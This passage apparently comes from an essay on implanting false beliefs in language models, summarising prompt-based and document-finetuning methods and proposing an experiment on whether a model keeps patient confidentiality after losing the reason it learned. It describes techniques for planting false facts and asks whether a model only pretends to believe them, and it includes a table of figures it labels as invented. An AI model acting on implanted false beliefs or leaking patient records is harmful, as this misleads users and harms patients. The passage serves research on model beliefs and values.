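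Persuasive instructions affected the model's work but often failed as soon as anyone challenged the belief. Altering the model directly did poorly on nearly every test. Training the model on documents produced beliefs that mostly survived arguments against them and hardly weakened when the model thought for longer.

Training a model on documents to implant a false fact worked less well when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. The Tibetan monastics who rejected a lasting self but still feared its destruction were similarly inconsistent. In both cases, asking only one question would have given a misleading picture of what had changed.

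Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for a way to avoid training a new model on documents for every set of facts. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about false facts, each time putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then gave it new false facts in the same place. To count as believing a fact, the model had to act on it without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000.

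The model's beliefs were weaker than they looked. When a user replied that authoritative sources disagreed, the model gave up the false fact more often than models trained on documents about that fact alone. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and it scored higher. They warn that this makes the score less trustworthy, because they had trained the model on what they were measuring. Psychologists have the same difficulty with participants who guess which answer the experimenter wants.

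As a separate check, the researchers translated the model's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact, but rare in the trained model. This suggests that the trained model was not only pretending to accept the false facts, although a model could reject a statement internally in a way this count misses.

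### The experiment that would settle it

None of these experiments tests whether a model keeps a value after losing the reason given for it, and a search found no others that do. Slocum and colleagues say their work does not cover moral beliefs. A model's values probably depend very little on beliefs such as what temperature people use to bake cakes.

The methods for such a test already exist. Researchers could train some models to keep patients' secrets by showing them examples, and others with the same examples plus a reason, namely that patients who fear leaks avoid treatment. They could then use invented documents to convince half of each group that leaks have no such effect, and give the other half a false belief about cakes. The tests of Slocum and colleagues would show whether the new belief had taken hold. Afterwards, all the models would get a tempting request for a patient's records.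 The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Training | Leaks after a false belief about cakes | Leaks after losing the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 15% | 16% |
| Examples and the reason | 3% | 20% |

In this case the reason made models more reliable only as long as they believed it. Leaks rose by 17 percentage points among models that had learned the reason and then lost it, compared with 1 point among the others, so losing the reason would account for about 16 points. If the leak rate after losing the reason were 4%, the reason would have helped to form the habit and then become unnecessary, as Bayle would have predicted. The experiment would need to test several different values and reasons, because a model may have read many other arguments for medical secrecy before the experiment.

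Keeping a rule after its reason fails is also not always good. If a model warns people against a drug because of one study, and the study turns out to be fraudulent, the model should stop warning them. Former white supremacists would have been glad to lose their old reactions along with their old beliefs. But patients spoke to their doctors in confidence, which is a reason to keep their secrets even if leaks don't deter anyone from seeking treatment. Before running the test, researchers would have to decide which rules a model should keep when the reasons it learned for them turn out to be false.
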